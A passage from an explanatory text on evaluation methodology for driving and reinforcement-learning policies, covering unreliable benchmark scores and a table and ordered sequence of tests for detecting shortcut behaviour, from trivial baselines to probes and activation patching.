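When an evaluation score is unreliable, researchers should improve the test before changing the policy. On nuScenes, the usual scores would have led them to reject a planner that was better at turning. Li and colleagues consider better datasets and scores more urgent than further progress on nuScenes, though they warn that the scores involve trade-offs and are hard to combine. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop evaluation because it is fast, and blames its failures on the choice of test scenes and metrics. This is partly right, since an open-loop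 test with more varied driving exposed the planner without cameras, but open-loop tests can't show how a planner handles its own mistakes.

The humanoid's score had the same weakness. Some researchers had counted 2,500 points as success, which a humanoid could reach by standing still.

### Choosing and ordering the tests

| Test | Cost | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a trivial rule | Minutes | The benchmark | Trying the wrong rule and concluding that none works |
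| Blank an input | A few test runs | The policy's inputs | Mistaking confusion at a strange input for lost information |
| Swap in another valid input | A few test runs | The policy's inputs | Mistaking lack of skill for lack of attention |
| Change the environment | Test runs, plus building the variant | The simulator or a physical set-up | Mistaking added difficulty for a broken shortcut |
| Train a blind baseline | Several full training runs | The training data or environment, and the reward | Comparing two poorly trained policies |
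| Draw a saliency map | Seconds to minutes | The network's outputs, and often its weights | Mistaking influence for need |
| Train a linear probe | Recorded runs and a quick fit | Internal activations | Mistaking stored information for used information |
| Inject or block activations | Many test runs | The ability to change activations | Mistaking damage for evidence of a role |
| Extract or prune a small policy | Many runs and some retraining | The policy and the environment | Searching for the wrong kind of simplicity |

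The last error is easy to make because a search for one kind of simple policy can miss another. Kohler and colleagues found small programs that solve Pong and the half-cheetah, but none that reached their threshold of 2,000 points in Seaquest. Danesh and colleagues had reduced a Seaquest policy to a fixed sequence that scored 2,580. The actions in that sequence don't depend on the screen, but it has 1,679 states, so a search for short programs that react to the screen wouldn't find it.

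A sensible order starts with the cheap tests and leaves the network's internals until there is a specific question about them:

1. Score a few trivial rules, such as always taking the same action or holding the current speed. Even a search for good oscillators took Raffin and colleagues two minutes on an ordinary processor for the half-cheetah, compared with 80 for SAC.
2. Swap the suspect input for another valid one and record what the policy tries to do as well as whether it succeeds. A saliency map can help in choosing what to swap.
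3. Change the environment so that the suspected shortcut and the intended behaviour lead to different actions, and let the policy act.
4. Train a blind baseline under the same incentive, with several random seeds, and compare it with the best policy that has the input.
5. If the input is valuable but the policy doesn't use it properly, train a probe to see whether the information reaches the network, then block or inject activations to see where it loses its influence.
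6. Repair the suspected cause, retrain and repeat the third test in every kind of situation the policy will face. Xie and Alanwar's jointly trained policy would pass if a researcher repeated the test only in scenes where the instruction was needed.
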